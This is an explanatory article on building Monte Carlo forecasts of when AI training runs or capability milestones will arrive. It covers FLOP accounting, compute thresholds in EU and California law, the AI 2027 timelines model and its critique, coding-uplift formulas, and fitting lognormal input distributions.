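# Monte Carlo forecasts of AI training-run timelines: building the model, reading the distribution and finding what drives it

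## What a training-run forecast estimates, and why it samples at random

A Monte Carlo forecast of AI training-run timelines estimates when developers will carry out a training run of a given size, or one large enough to produce a given capability. The forecaster writes a formula for the date and gives each uncertain quantity in it a range instead of a single value. A computer then picks a value at random from each range, calculates the date, and repeats this thousands of times. The forecast is the full set of dates, which people usually summarize as a middle date and a span around it.

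### Training runs and their size

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The developer starts with a network whose internal numbers, called parameters, are arbitrary, then feeds it data and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to improve the output. Forecasters measure the size of a run in FLOP (floating-point operations), the individual additions and multiplications that the chips perform. FLOP is an amount of computation, but it is easily confused with FLOP per second, the speed that chip makers quote, because the abbreviations look almost the same.

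The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two common ways to count the operations (FLOP) in a training run. The first multiplies the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their peak speed, and the fraction of that peak they reached in practice. An image model that took 200,000 chip-hours, on chips running at half their peak of 300 trillion operations a second, needed about 10²³ FLOP. The second method uses the size of the model and its training data. For many language models, the total is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, where a token is a word or piece of a word in the training data. The 6 comes from about two operations per parameter to process each token and four more to work out the adjustments. A model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP.

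Sizes like these are easier to compare in factors of ten. For example, 10²⁷ FLOP is two factors of ten larger than 10²⁵ FLOP. The compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 factors of ten a year, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research group Epoch AI last updated in November 2026. The growth comes from more chips working in parallel, longer runs and better chips.

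Which computation to count is partly a matter of convention. The European Commission includes fine-tuning (further training after the main run) and the generation of synthetic training data, even data the developer later discards, but excludes safety evaluations and failed experiments. It also allows a 30% error in a company's estimate. If runs grow fivefold a year, 30% is about two months of growth, so the counting rules are seldom the main concern in a forecast that spans a decade.

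### Why anyone needs the date

Some laws regulate AI models according to the FLOP used to train them. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", and its developer must then evaluate the model, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. Because companies reserve their chips well ahead, under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the main run begins, so each developer already has to make a small forecast. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial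 and reward) as well as the original run.

A regulator who wants to know how many models will fall under such a rule in three years needs a forecast for the whole industry, such as Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The first model in its data above 10²⁶ FLOP was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025. If trends held, there would be around 30 notable models above that size by the start of 2027 (about 10 in a pessimistic scenario and 80 in an optimistic one) and more than 200 by 2030. A threshold meant for a few leading models can therefore end up covering dozens. The EU was facing this problem by April 2026, when Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that tens of models would soon pass the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

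People who work on safety use dates differently, because they have to prepare protections before the dangerous capability exists, and some protections take years to develop. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe Google DeepMind's plan, which schedules these preparations using forecasts of when a model will reach a dangerous level of capability. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that powerful AI would arrive by 2030, so they concentrated on measures that a developer can add to present training methods at short notice. The width of their uncertainty shaped the plan at least as much as any central date, so a forecast of a single year would have been little use to them.

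### Three different events

Timeline forecasts can be about quite different events, and comparing them as if they were about the same event causes much confusion.

A forecast can estimate the date of a training run of fixed size. The required increase in compute is nearly known. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, as the largest known training run, so a run of 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would be about 100 times as large. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast developers will reach that size, and some is about undisclosed runs. The forecaster also has to define the date, because a long run can start in one year and finish in the next, and the public may hear of it later still. Training times have been growing by a factor of about 1.4 a year, and Epoch AI expects them to reach nine months around 2027, the length beyond which runs stop making economic sense.

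When the target is a run large enough for some capability, the required size is itself unknown, and it is often the least certain number in the forecast. It also shrinks over time, because better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. Forecasters account for this with effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP does what would once have taken 3 × 10²⁷. A capability can therefore arrive without a record-breaking run. In most simulations of the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), more of the progress comes from software than from larger runs. This also weakens legal thresholds set in FLOP. Regulators can observe and administer them fairly easily, but *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026)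 points out that the amount of compute does not determine what a model can do.

A forecast can also estimate when the capability appears in use. A company with a system that could replace its programmers may keep it in-house for months, for legal or strategic reasons. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability from its deployment in products, and both from measurable effects on society. The gaps vary widely. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. So a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. Which date matters depends on the decision. A security agency should care about when a dangerous capability first exists, while a labour ministry can usually wait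 for signs of use.

### From brains to benchmarks

These models have developed mostly through new answers to the question of how much compute is enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec, in 1988, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, about a decade later, estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and extrapolated hardware trends to find when computers would match it. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, reasoned in the same way. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, shifted the comparison from running a brain to training one. Cotra's "biological anchors" report also converted algorithmic progress into its equivalent in training compute, which is how effective compute entered these forecasts. Tom Davidson's 2023 model kept an anchor of this kind and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up its own development by doing part of AI research.

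Epoch AI's Direct Approach, also from 2023, did not use biological reference points. Epoch's 2025 GATE model returned to Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement but placed the automation of research inside a model of the wider economy. The timelines model published in April 2025 for *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, relied instead on measured performance. It extrapolated the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that an AI completes at a stated success rate, as measured by the evaluation group METR. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced it with the AI Futures Model, which still sets the effective compute requirement from time horizons but treats AI's contribution to AI research in more detail. One of its milestones is the Automated Coder, reached when a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its coding AI.

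### Why one best guess is not enough

All these models have inputs that nobody knows exactly, such as the yearly growth of training compute. A Monte Carlo forecast gives each input a distribution, which describes how likely different values are, instead of a single value. Epoch AI puts past growth at about fivefold a year, with a 90% confidence interval from fourfold to sixfold. A forecaster could turn that into a distribution centred on five, with a 5% chance of less than four and a 5% chance of more than six. The distribution for future growth should probably be wider, because the interval only covers uncertainty about the past trend, not about whether it will continue.

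Percentiles describe a distribution. The outcome has a 10% chance of falling below the 10th percentile and a 50% chance of falling below the 50th percentile, or median.

A draw is one random set of values for all the inputs and the date the model computes from it. The smallest useful example has two inputs: the factors of ten still needed and the factors of ten gained per year. Dividing the first by the second gives the wait in years. Here are five invented draws, with the wait counted from the start of 2027.

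| Draw | Factors of ten still to climb | Factors of ten gained per year | Years to wait | Date (start of year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.40 | 5 | 2032 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2 | 2029 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 0.25 | 16 | 2043 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.00 | 1 | 2028 |
| 5 | 3.0 | 0.50 | 6 | 2033 |

In order, the dates are 2028, 2029, 2032, 2033 and 2043, so the median is 2032. Two of the five are before 2030, so the simulation gives a 40% chance of a date before 2030. Five draws are far too few for a real forecast. With several thousand, the forecaster can also read off the 10th and 90th percentiles, which bound the 80% interval.

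A simpler method is to enter one best guess for each input. The middle values in the table are 2.0 factors of ten to gain and 0.50 gained per year, which gives four years and a date of 2031. A single date doesn't show how likely arrival is before 2030, or whether a planner should take 2043 seriously.

The best-guess answer can also be off-centre. Suppose there are two factors of ten to climb and the best guess for growth is 0.50 factors of ten a year, so the wait is four years. If growth is half as fast, the wait is four years longer, but if it is twice as fast, the wait is only two years shorter. If those two outcomes are equally likely, the average wait is longer than the best guess. The median can differ from the best-guess answer too. It does by a year in the table, although with five draws some of that difference is due to chance.

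Another shortcut is to set every input to its favourable end for a best case and its unfavourable end for a worst case. The resulting range is hard to interpret. If each of two unrelated inputs has a 10% chance of turning out at least as badly as its "worst" value, the chance that both do is 1%. With six such inputs, the chance that all do is one in a million. Random draws avoid this problem because they combine high and low values about as often as the forecaster believes they would occur together.

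The simulated dates contain no information about the world beyond what the forecaster put into the formula and the ranges. Running more draws reduces random sampling error but does not correct a bad range. If 40% of draws give a date before 2030, someone who accepts the formula and the ranges should give that outcome a 40% chance. The simulation is useful because hardly anyone can combine half a dozen uncertain quantities in their head. The AI Futures Project says that only some of the values in its model rest on data and that the rest are "intuitive guesses". When it replaced the *AI 2027* model, its median date for the full automation of coding moved about three to five years later, and it attributes more of that change to better modelling than to new observations.

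## Writing the formula that turns inputs into a date

Dividing the factors of ten still to climb by the factors of ten gained per year gives the right wait only if runs grow by the same factor every year. Suppose the largest run today took C FLOP, and write g for the factors of ten gained per year. After t years the largest run takes C × 10^(g × t) FLOP. The forecaster wants the t at which this equals the target size. Dividing both sides by C and taking base-10 logarithms leaves g × t on one side and log₁₀(target ÷ C) on the other. That logarithm is the number of factors of ten still to climb, or D, so:

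years to wait = D / g

Because D is a logarithm, a large error in the target moves the date only modestly. If runs grow by 0.6 factors of ten a year and the forecaster sets the target ten times too low, the forecast date is too early by 1 / 0.6, or about 1.7 years. Errors in g matter more when D is large, because halving g doubles the wait.

### A running example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. They are round enough to check by hand, and nobody should read them as a forecast.

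| Input | Median | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| D, factors of ten still to climb | 3 | 1.5 to 6 |
| g, factors of ten gained per year | 0.6 (about 4x a year) | 0.4 to 0.9 (about 2.5x to 8x a year) |

Both inputs have lognormal distributions, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each input is therefore as likely to exceed its median by a given factor as to fall below it by that factor. D has a 10% chance of falling below half its median and a 10% chance of exceeding twice its median. For g, the corresponding factor is 1.5. Lognormal inputs are also always positive, which is convenient for g because zero growth would give no date. The two inputs are independent, so a high D in a given draw doesn't make a high g more or less likely.

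The median-input run sets both inputs to their medians, which gives 3 / 0.6 = 5 years. If the forecast period starts at the beginning of 2027, the resulting date is the beginning of 2032.

### Putting real numbers in

A training run 1,000 times (three factors of ten) larger than Grok 4, the current record, would take 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP. On Epoch AI's trend of 0.7 factors of ten a year (a doubling every 5.2 months), it would be 3 / 0.7 = 4.3 years away. The example's median of 0.6 is a little low for compute alone. It equals fourfold growth a year, the low end of Epoch's 90% interval.

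The choice of starting point can make the forecast date too early, as a nearer target shows. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) asks forecasters whether anyone will train a model with at least 10²⁷ FLOP before June 2027. That is twice Grok 4's training compute, so D is 0.3 and the wait is 0.3 / 0.7 years, or about five months. Grok 4 already held the record when the question opened in September 2025, so the trend would have carried the record past 10²⁷ in early 2026. A year after the question opened, Grok 4 was still at the top of Epoch's list.

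There are a few possible explanations. Some developer may have done a larger run without disclosing it. Epoch's trend also describes the top five models, and a single record can be well above it for a while. Growth at the very top may also have slowed. Someone who starts the clock today at 5 × 10²⁶ is in effect assuming this slowdown, perhaps without noticing, so the starting size needs a date attached to it.

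The largest run may be the wrong starting point for a capability target. On 5 December 2026, backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quoted Anthropic's statement that its frontier models for the most part used no more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and "in many cases they used considerably less". A reply to that post pointed out that the statement covers most of the Claude models released in 2026, so the biggest ones may have used more. Still, some models that pushed the frontier of capability used at most a fifth of Grok 4's training compute. A fivefold difference is 0.7 factors of ten, or one year of growth at Epoch's rate. Two forecasters with the same target and the same g could therefore get dates a year apart because one measured D from the largest run and the other from a very capable smaller one.

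### Choosing what to count

Effective compute is meant to deal with this problem by accounting for better algorithms, which also changes g. Because effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the yearly gains add on a log scale. If training compute grows fivefold a year (0.70 factors of ten) and algorithms become three times as efficient each year (0.48, an illustrative figure), effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, or 1.18 factors of ten. D and g must be in the same units. A common mistake is to take D from an estimate in effective compute and g from Epoch's growth rate for raw compute, which in this example would make the wait about 70% too long.

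The sum is exact only if better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every size of run, and many do not. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which mixture of experts, a network design, improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ FLOP but by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. In such a case, some apparent algorithmic progress depends on runs getting larger and would shrink if runs stopped growing.

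The same division works if D is measured in something other than FLOP, as long as that measure of progress rises at a steady rate. The AI Futures Project now displays its results on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines many benchmarks. In the project's model, the index rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute. In August 2026 the project put the frontier at 161 points, rising by 15 a year (Epoch AI gives 14). If a forecaster thought some capability needed 191 points, the wait would be (191 − 161) / 15 = 2 years.

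Pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training, is another candidate. Kaplan (2026) says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows, so it would be a poor choice for a capability that comes mainly from reinforcement learning.

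### When growth changes along the way

If g is constant, reaching D takes D / g years. If g changes, the forecaster adds up the gains year by year until the total reaches D.

The growth rate may change, partly because training runs cannot keep getting longer. Longer runs contribute roughly 0.15 of the 0.7 factors of ten of growth each year, and that contribution stops once runs reach the nine-month limit. Epoch AI thinks overall growth could then slow, though developers could compensate by using more chips. If they did not, and growth fell to 0.55 after one more year at 0.7, a climb of three factors of ten would take 5.2 years instead of 4.3.

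More elaborate models mostly differ in the rule they use for changing g. In some of them a second formula sets D as well.

### Davidson's model: research that speeds itself up

Tom Davidson's 2023 model contains a rule of this kind, in which AI progress raises its own growth rate. At each short time step, the simulation computes the effective compute of the largest training run and, from that, the share of research tasks that AI can perform. This share rises gradually and reaches 100% when effective compute meets the forecaster's requirement for full automation. The model then adds AI labour to human labour, but the total rises less than proportionally, because research needs all its tasks done and people still have to do the ones that AI cannot. The extra research improves algorithms and chips, though each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. These improvements and higher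 spending determine the effective compute for the next step.

In terms of the basic formula, D is still an input but g depends on how much of D is already behind. A stripped-down version shows the effect. Take the medians of the running example, D = 3 and g = 0.6, and let growth rise in a straight line with the distance climbed until, at the target, it is m times its starting value. Each small piece of the climb takes its own length divided by the growth rate at that point, and adding up the pieces gives

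years to wait = (D / g) × ln(m) / (m − 1)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If growth doubles by the end, the wait falls from 5 years to about 3.5. If it rises tenfold, the wait is 1.3 years. Doubling the final growth rate does not halve the wait, because for most of the climb the speed-up is still small.

The loop keeps accelerating only if the extra research labour outweighs the diminishing returns. Roughly, with a fixed stock of chips, fully automated research can keep speeding up if doubling all the research ever done on algorithms more than doubles their efficiency, but progress slows down if efficiency less than doubles. Scale-dependent algorithms make acceleration less likely, because training runs on a fixed stock of chips cannot grow enough to get their full benefit. Davidson thinks this effect is small, based on a guess that companies measure their algorithmic progress every few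 months, and asks them to publish the data that would settle the question.

There is now some evidence that g can rise in this way. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found Anthropic developing its systems about twice as fast as a year ago. This finding is hard to turn into an input because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also concerns one company's rate of progress, not the growth of training compute across the industry. It is a good reason to let g rise in the formula, but it doesn't determine m.

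A measured speed-up can also be counted twice. If AI is already helping researchers, today's growth rate includes that help, and a model that treats today's rate as the human-only rate will add it again. The AI Futures Project found a related problem in its own code, which assumed that present progress matched what people would have achieved without AI. That was nearly true at first but became less so, and it would have made the predicted dates too early. The August 2026 version dropped the assumption. It also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, because a better algorithm doesn't improve a model's abilities until someone trains a model with it. That delay weakens the feedback loop and makes very fast accelerations less likely.

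### A three-input model of coding uplift

The simplest recent model is based on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses it to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive. The inputs are the uplift today, the uplift at that milestone, and a doubling time.

What doubles is the uplift minus one. An uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference to engineers' speed, so the excess over 1 is AI's contribution. If that contribution doubles at regular intervals:

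doublings needed = log₂((target uplift − 1) / (present uplift − 1))

The wait is the number of doublings multiplied by the doubling time.

Daniel Kokotajlo's median estimates are a present uplift of 2x, a target of 20x and a doubling time of 5 months. The excess over 1x has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Uplift reaches 3x after five months, 5x after ten, 9x after fifteen and 17x after twenty. Counting from the estimates' publication in mid-August 2026, it reaches 20x in May 2028.

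This is still D / g. D is the climb from 1 to 19, or 1.28 factors of ten, and g is a doubling every five months, or 0.72 factors of ten a year.

Because the formula takes a logarithm, changing the target uplift moves the date relatively little. The group's full model has a median uplift of 32x at the Automated Coder, which the group lowered to 20x because people can also use AI on coding tasks where it is less efficient than they are. Using 32x instead adds less than four months. The date is more sensitive to present uplift, because the formula subtracts one from it. Kokotajlo considers 1.04x something like a lower bound, from a METR study whose results METR itself thought too low. At 1.04x, the excess is only 0.04 and the wait is 44 months. At 4x, the average in an April 2026 survey of Anthropic's staff, the wait is 13 months.

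The doubling time also rests on little evidence. In Anthropic's surveys, uplift rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months. The excess over 1x therefore grew twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthen the doubling time to about 3.5 months because the later survey covered a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo lengthens it further to five months, partly in deference to colleagues who think the pace is slower. Employees probably overestimate how much AI helps them, but a constant bias would affect the estimated growth rate less than the estimated level of uplift.

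The AI Futures Project gives two reasons for using uplift, even though time horizons are easier to measure. Nobody knows which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does, whereas the required uplift is much less uncertain. Excess uplift also seems to grow closer to exponentially than time horizons do, so the forecast depends less on a guess about the curve's shape.

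In the full model, uplift does not follow this simple curve exactly. AI takes over coding tasks along an S-shaped path, which shortens the doubling time as the Automated Coder gets close. Growth in effective compute also changes as AI does more of the research and the supply of researchers and chips changes. The simulation calculates the uplift at the milestone instead of taking it as an input. Kokotajlo's overall median, which combines the full model with a little judgment, was November 2027, half a year earlier than the simple formula gives. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown.

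### Growth in which each doubling is quicker than the last

Some forecasters think the time horizon will grow faster than exponentially even without help from automated research. The usual formula makes each doubling take a fixed fraction less time than the one before.

Call the first doubling time T and the shrink fraction s. With s = 10%, the doublings take T, 0.9T, 0.81T and so on. Writing r for 1 − s, the total time for n doublings is

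total = T × (1 + r + r² + … + r^(n−1))

Multiplying both sides by r gives the same list shifted along by one place. Subtracting the shifted list from the original cancels everything except the first and last terms, which leaves total × (1 − r) = T × (1 − rⁿ). Since 1 − r is s,

total = T × (1 − rⁿ) / s

As n increases, rⁿ shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T / s, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and a shrink fraction of 10%, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months.

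The time-horizon part of the *AI 2027* model used these as its central values and started from a horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success. The table compares that curve with a constant doubling time of 4.5 months and leaves out the model's other adjustments.

| Doublings | Time horizon reached | Months, constant doubling time | Months, each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 hours | 22.5 | 18.4 |
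| 10 | 256 hours (about six weeks of work) | 45 | 29.3 |
| 16 | 16,000 hours (about eight years of work) | 72 | 36.7 |
| 30 | 270 million hours | 135 | 43.1 |

The curves are close for the first few doublings, so it is hard to tell them apart from a short record of past data. Later, if doubling times shrink, the target horizon has little effect on the forecast date. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, the model's two main forecasters, disagreed by a factor of about 80 on the horizon a superhuman coder would need, with estimates of ten years of work and a month and a half. That disagreement shifts the forecast date by more than two years if doubling times are constant, but by less than eight months if they shrink.

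The starting point drops out even more completely, because T / s does not contain it.

### titotal's critique and the reply

In June 2025 titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist, published a long critique of the *AI 2027* timelines model, much of it about this curve. Lifland had given the curve 45% of the probability, with 45% on ordinary exponential growth and 10% on something slower. The original code fixed the shrink fraction, one of the most influential numbers in the model, at exactly 10% in every draw that used the accelerating curve. It also fixed the starting horizon at 15 minutes, although METR's chart of the measurements had clear error bars. When titotal put a date in 2030 into the central curve, the result was a complex number, because the curve reaches infinity before then.

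In one test, a Reddit user changed the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a reduction by a factor of 60 billion, or nearly 36 doublings. With constant doublings of 4.5 months, this should add more than 13 years, yet the simulated dates still peaked in mid-2026. The accelerating draws hardly responded. By the formula above, starting from 15 nanoseconds delays the date of a six-week horizon by only 15 months and doesn't delay the date of an infinite horizon at all. The median did move, to 2035, because more than half of the draws used other curves. Peter Johnson, another critic, argued that because nearly half of the draws were accelerating, they fixed most of the distribution below the median, whatever anyone believed about present AI.

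titotal also objected to the reasons for using the curve in the first place. One was that going from a week-long task to a year-long one takes fewer new skills than going from an hour to a week. titotal doubted this, since short tasks have many more tutorials and worked examples for an AI to learn from. A different accelerating curve fitted the same measurements equally well and had no infinity in it. How far such a choice moves the date is a matter for sensitivity analysis, but it was enough to show that the data had not selected this curve.

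The authors replied briefly at the time and in detail later that year. They kept the idea of accelerating growth and said they should have given it more weight. They argued that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because there would be no length at which it started to fail. If building that AI took a finite amount of effective compute, the horizon must at some stage grow faster than exponentially. They also argued that very long tasks depend mostly on general skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes, which carry over between tasks better than specialised knowledge does.

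Much of this disagreement is about what a time horizon measures. If a "ten-year task" just means one that takes a person ten years, an AI that beats people at everything can do all of them. If the number stands for the difficulty of the task itself, there will always be something harder, and an infinite horizon makes little sense. The paper uses the human-relative meaning, which fits METR's definition, but its conclusion still depends on some details of scoring. METR counts the share of tasks an AI completes, so an AI could be better than people at every length and still have a finite measured horizon if its own success rate kept falling as tasks got longer. The paper acknowledges this possibility but considers it less likely.

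They answered the nanosecond test by saying that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, a much less capable AI should face a much longer first doubling, and the whole curve should shift to a later date. If the curve starts 36 doublings earlier, and each earlier doubling is longer in the same proportion, the first doubling takes about 16 years instead of 4.5 months, and the horizon reaches infinity after roughly 160 years. This defends the curve well but the code less well, because the code took the starting horizon and the first doubling time as separate, unlinked inputs. Lifland conceded that the model had in effect tied the amount of acceleration to the present horizon.

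The critique also found a bug in the part of the model where AI speeds up research. The research speed-up was meant to rise from about 1.1x to 8.5x by the time of the superhuman coder. The code set the halfway point at the geometric mean of those two numbers, which is 3.1x. Lifland had intended to subtract one from each number first, as in the uplift formula, take the geometric mean of 0.1 and 7.5, and add one back, which gives 1.9x. The faulty version also implied that AI was slowing research down in 2022. Fixing the bug made the median date about nine months later. All the corrections together, including Johnson's and some of the forecasters' own, moved Lifland's median in the time-horizon model from August 2027 to November 2029 and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%.

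The shrink fraction soon received its own distribution. The replacement model of December 2025 went further and measured the shrinkage in effective compute instead of months. Each doubling of the horizon needs a fixed fraction less effective compute than the last, with a median of 8% less. In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland explained that the inputs to AI progress will not keep growing at a steady rate. Investment and hiring cannot expand at their present pace for many more years, while automated research could speed growth up. A curve based on calendar time would miss both effects. Lifland now puts about 90% probability on accelerating growth, but with a wide spread that includes values practically equivalent to constant doubling times.

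This change also separates D from g, which the old curve had combined. The curve now sets D, and the growth of effective compute sets g. If the next doubling of the horizon needed 0.24 factors of ten of effective compute (an invented figure) and each later doubling needed 8% less than the one before, reaching an infinite horizon would require 0.24 / 0.08 = 3 factors of ten. At 0.6 factors of ten a year, that takes 5 years, as in the running example. If each doubling needed only 1% less than the one before, it would require 24 factors of ten and take 40 years. No existing measurement can rule out either percentage, which is one reason the AI Futures Project looked for an alternative and chose uplift.

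## Choosing ranges for the inputs and the links between them

When no measurement determines an input's value, the forecaster must choose a range for it and decide whether it is correlated with the other inputs. These choices can affect the spread of forecast dates as much as the choice of formula does.

### Where the numbers come from

A measured trend is usually the best starting point, but the modeller has to choose which data to include. Epoch AI's Direct Approach forecasts transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of its inputs is the yearly growth in spending on large training runs. Epoch first used the trend among the very largest runs, which gave an 80% interval of 34% to 91% a year. In October 2023 it switched to the trend among all significant runs in its data, and the interval became 146% to 246%. The intervals don't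 overlap because each reflects uncertainty about a single trend and leaves out the larger uncertainty about which trend to use.

Sometimes the available trend is for a related quantity, not the one the model needs. Epoch had a measured rate of algorithmic progress for computer vision (0.4 orders of magnitude a year) but needed one for models that might be transformative. It multiplied the vision rate by a separate input for how much faster or slower progress in those models would be, and polled its own staff for that input's range. Because the guess is separate from the measurement, a critic can change either one alone.

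Other inputs are entirely guesses. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters. Its author, Thomas Kwa, calls their values "basically educated guesses" drawn from other models and from asking around. It helps to convert such a guess into a quantity people have opinions about. For example, one of Kwa's inputs is an exponent that ranges from 1.5 to 4.2. Across that range, AI must become between 4.5 and 67 times as efficient to go from automating half of research tasks to automating 73% of them. A colleague of Kwa's preferred a range starting at 2.1, which corresponds to a minimum of about 8 times.

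### Picking a shape

A normal distribution treats an error of a given size as equally likely in either direction, and it extends below zero. If g in the running example had a normal distribution with a median of 0.6 and an 80% interval of 0.2 to 1.0, nearly 3% of draws would have zero or negative growth and so produce no date. The running example uses lognormal distributions, which avoid this problem and suit most quantities that people know only to within a factor of two or ten.

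A uniform distribution makes all values in a range equally likely, while a log-uniform distribution makes each order of magnitude equally likely. Suppose the compute needed for some capability is between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP. A uniform distribution puts 90% of the draws above 10²⁹, which is rarely what people mean when they give that range. A log-uniform distribution puts a quarter of them there.

In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) examines whether AI research could keep accelerating with a fixed supply of chips and human researchers. The paper's simulation uses several of these shapes. Growth rates with a published confidence interval have lognormal distributions, while inputs with little more than a plausible minimum and maximum have uniform or log-uniform ones.

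A flat distribution can move the centre of an input without the forecaster intending it. Tadepalli's best guess for how easily one research task can substitute for another is 0.61, but the simulation draws it uniformly from 0 to 0.83, so about 73% of draws are below the best guess. A triangular distribution, which Kwa uses, can peak at the best guess and fall in straight lines to zero at either end. It is easy to explain, but like a flat distribution it gives no chance to values outside the range, so the ends have to be real limits, not values that only seem unlikely.

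### Turning percentiles into a lognormal

People find it easier to give percentiles than the parameters of a distribution. For example, one input to the Direct Approach is the "human slowdown" factor, which is how many times more text a human judge needs than an ideal judge to tell a model's writing from a person's. Epoch polled its staff and settled on a 15th percentile of 9.84, a median of 53.1 and an 85th percentile of 290.

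The first check is whether a lognormal fits. If it does, the median should be the same factor above the low percentile as it is below the high one. Here 53.1 / 9.84 = 5.40 and 290 / 53.1 = 5.46, which is close enough. If the factors had been 2 and 10, no lognormal would have passed through all three values, and the forecaster would have needed to use a different distribution or talk to the experts again.

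The bell curve for the logarithm is centred on ln(53.1) = 3.97. On any bell curve, the 15th and 85th percentiles are 1.036 standard deviations from the centre, so the standard deviation of the logarithm is

σ = ln(290 / 9.84) / (2 × 1.036) = 3.383 / 2.073 = 1.63

To draw a value, the computer picks a number z from a standard bell curve (mean 0, standard deviation 1) and calculates 53.1 × e^(1.63z). The fit also gives percentiles that no one was asked to estimate. The 10th and 90th, at z = −1.282 and z = 1.282, are about 6.6 and 430, close to the 6.60 and 433 in Convergence Analysis' *Now THIS is forecasting*, a guide to the Direct Approach.

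For other intervals, only the multiplier changes. It is 1.282 for an 80% interval, 1.645 for 90% and 1.960 for 95%. Published forecasts use all three intervals, so they are easy to mix up. If someone treated the running example's 80% interval for D (1.5 to 6) as a 90% interval, the fitted distribution's 80% interval would be only 1.7 to 5.1.

Another mistake is to enter the median as the mean. A few very large values pull the mean of the slowdown factor up to about 200, nearly four times the median of 53.1. If a forecaster entered 53.1 as the mean, with the same σ, the median would fall to 14.

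### From a slowdown factor to a compute requirement

The slowdown matters because the Direct Approach defines its target by a test, which a model passes if a human judge has to read a certain amount of its scientific writing before reliably telling it from an expert's. In Epoch's poll, the 80% interval for this amount was 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. A lognormal with that interval has a median of 21,000 tokens, or nearly four average-length scientific papers, although Epoch says it anchored the range to the length of a typical paper.

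Dividing the amount of text by the slowdown gives the amount an ideal judge would need, which is about 400 tokens at the medians. If the two inputs are independent, the 80% interval runs from 17 tokens (a short sentence) to about 9,300.

A scaling law, an equation fitted to the results of many training runs, converts the amount of text an ideal judge needs into compute. For the judge to need ten times as much text, the model's loss has to be ten times closer to its theoretical minimum. With the exponents at Epoch's central values, that takes about 6.5 orders of magnitude more compute. The 80% interval for the slowdown alone therefore spans almost 12 orders of magnitude of compute. That interval is based on a staff poll, and Epoch calls the slowdown perhaps the most subjective input in the model.

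Epoch then adjusts the distribution for the fact that training runs of around 10²⁵ FLOP, the largest at the time, had not produced transformative AI. It gives low requirements less weight instead of deleting every draw below 10²⁵, because a large enough run makes transformative AI likely within some period but doesn't guarantee it. If the requirement is R and the largest runs have size C, Epoch assumes that transformative AI arrives at an average rate of (C / R)^0.3 per year, which is once a year when C equals R.

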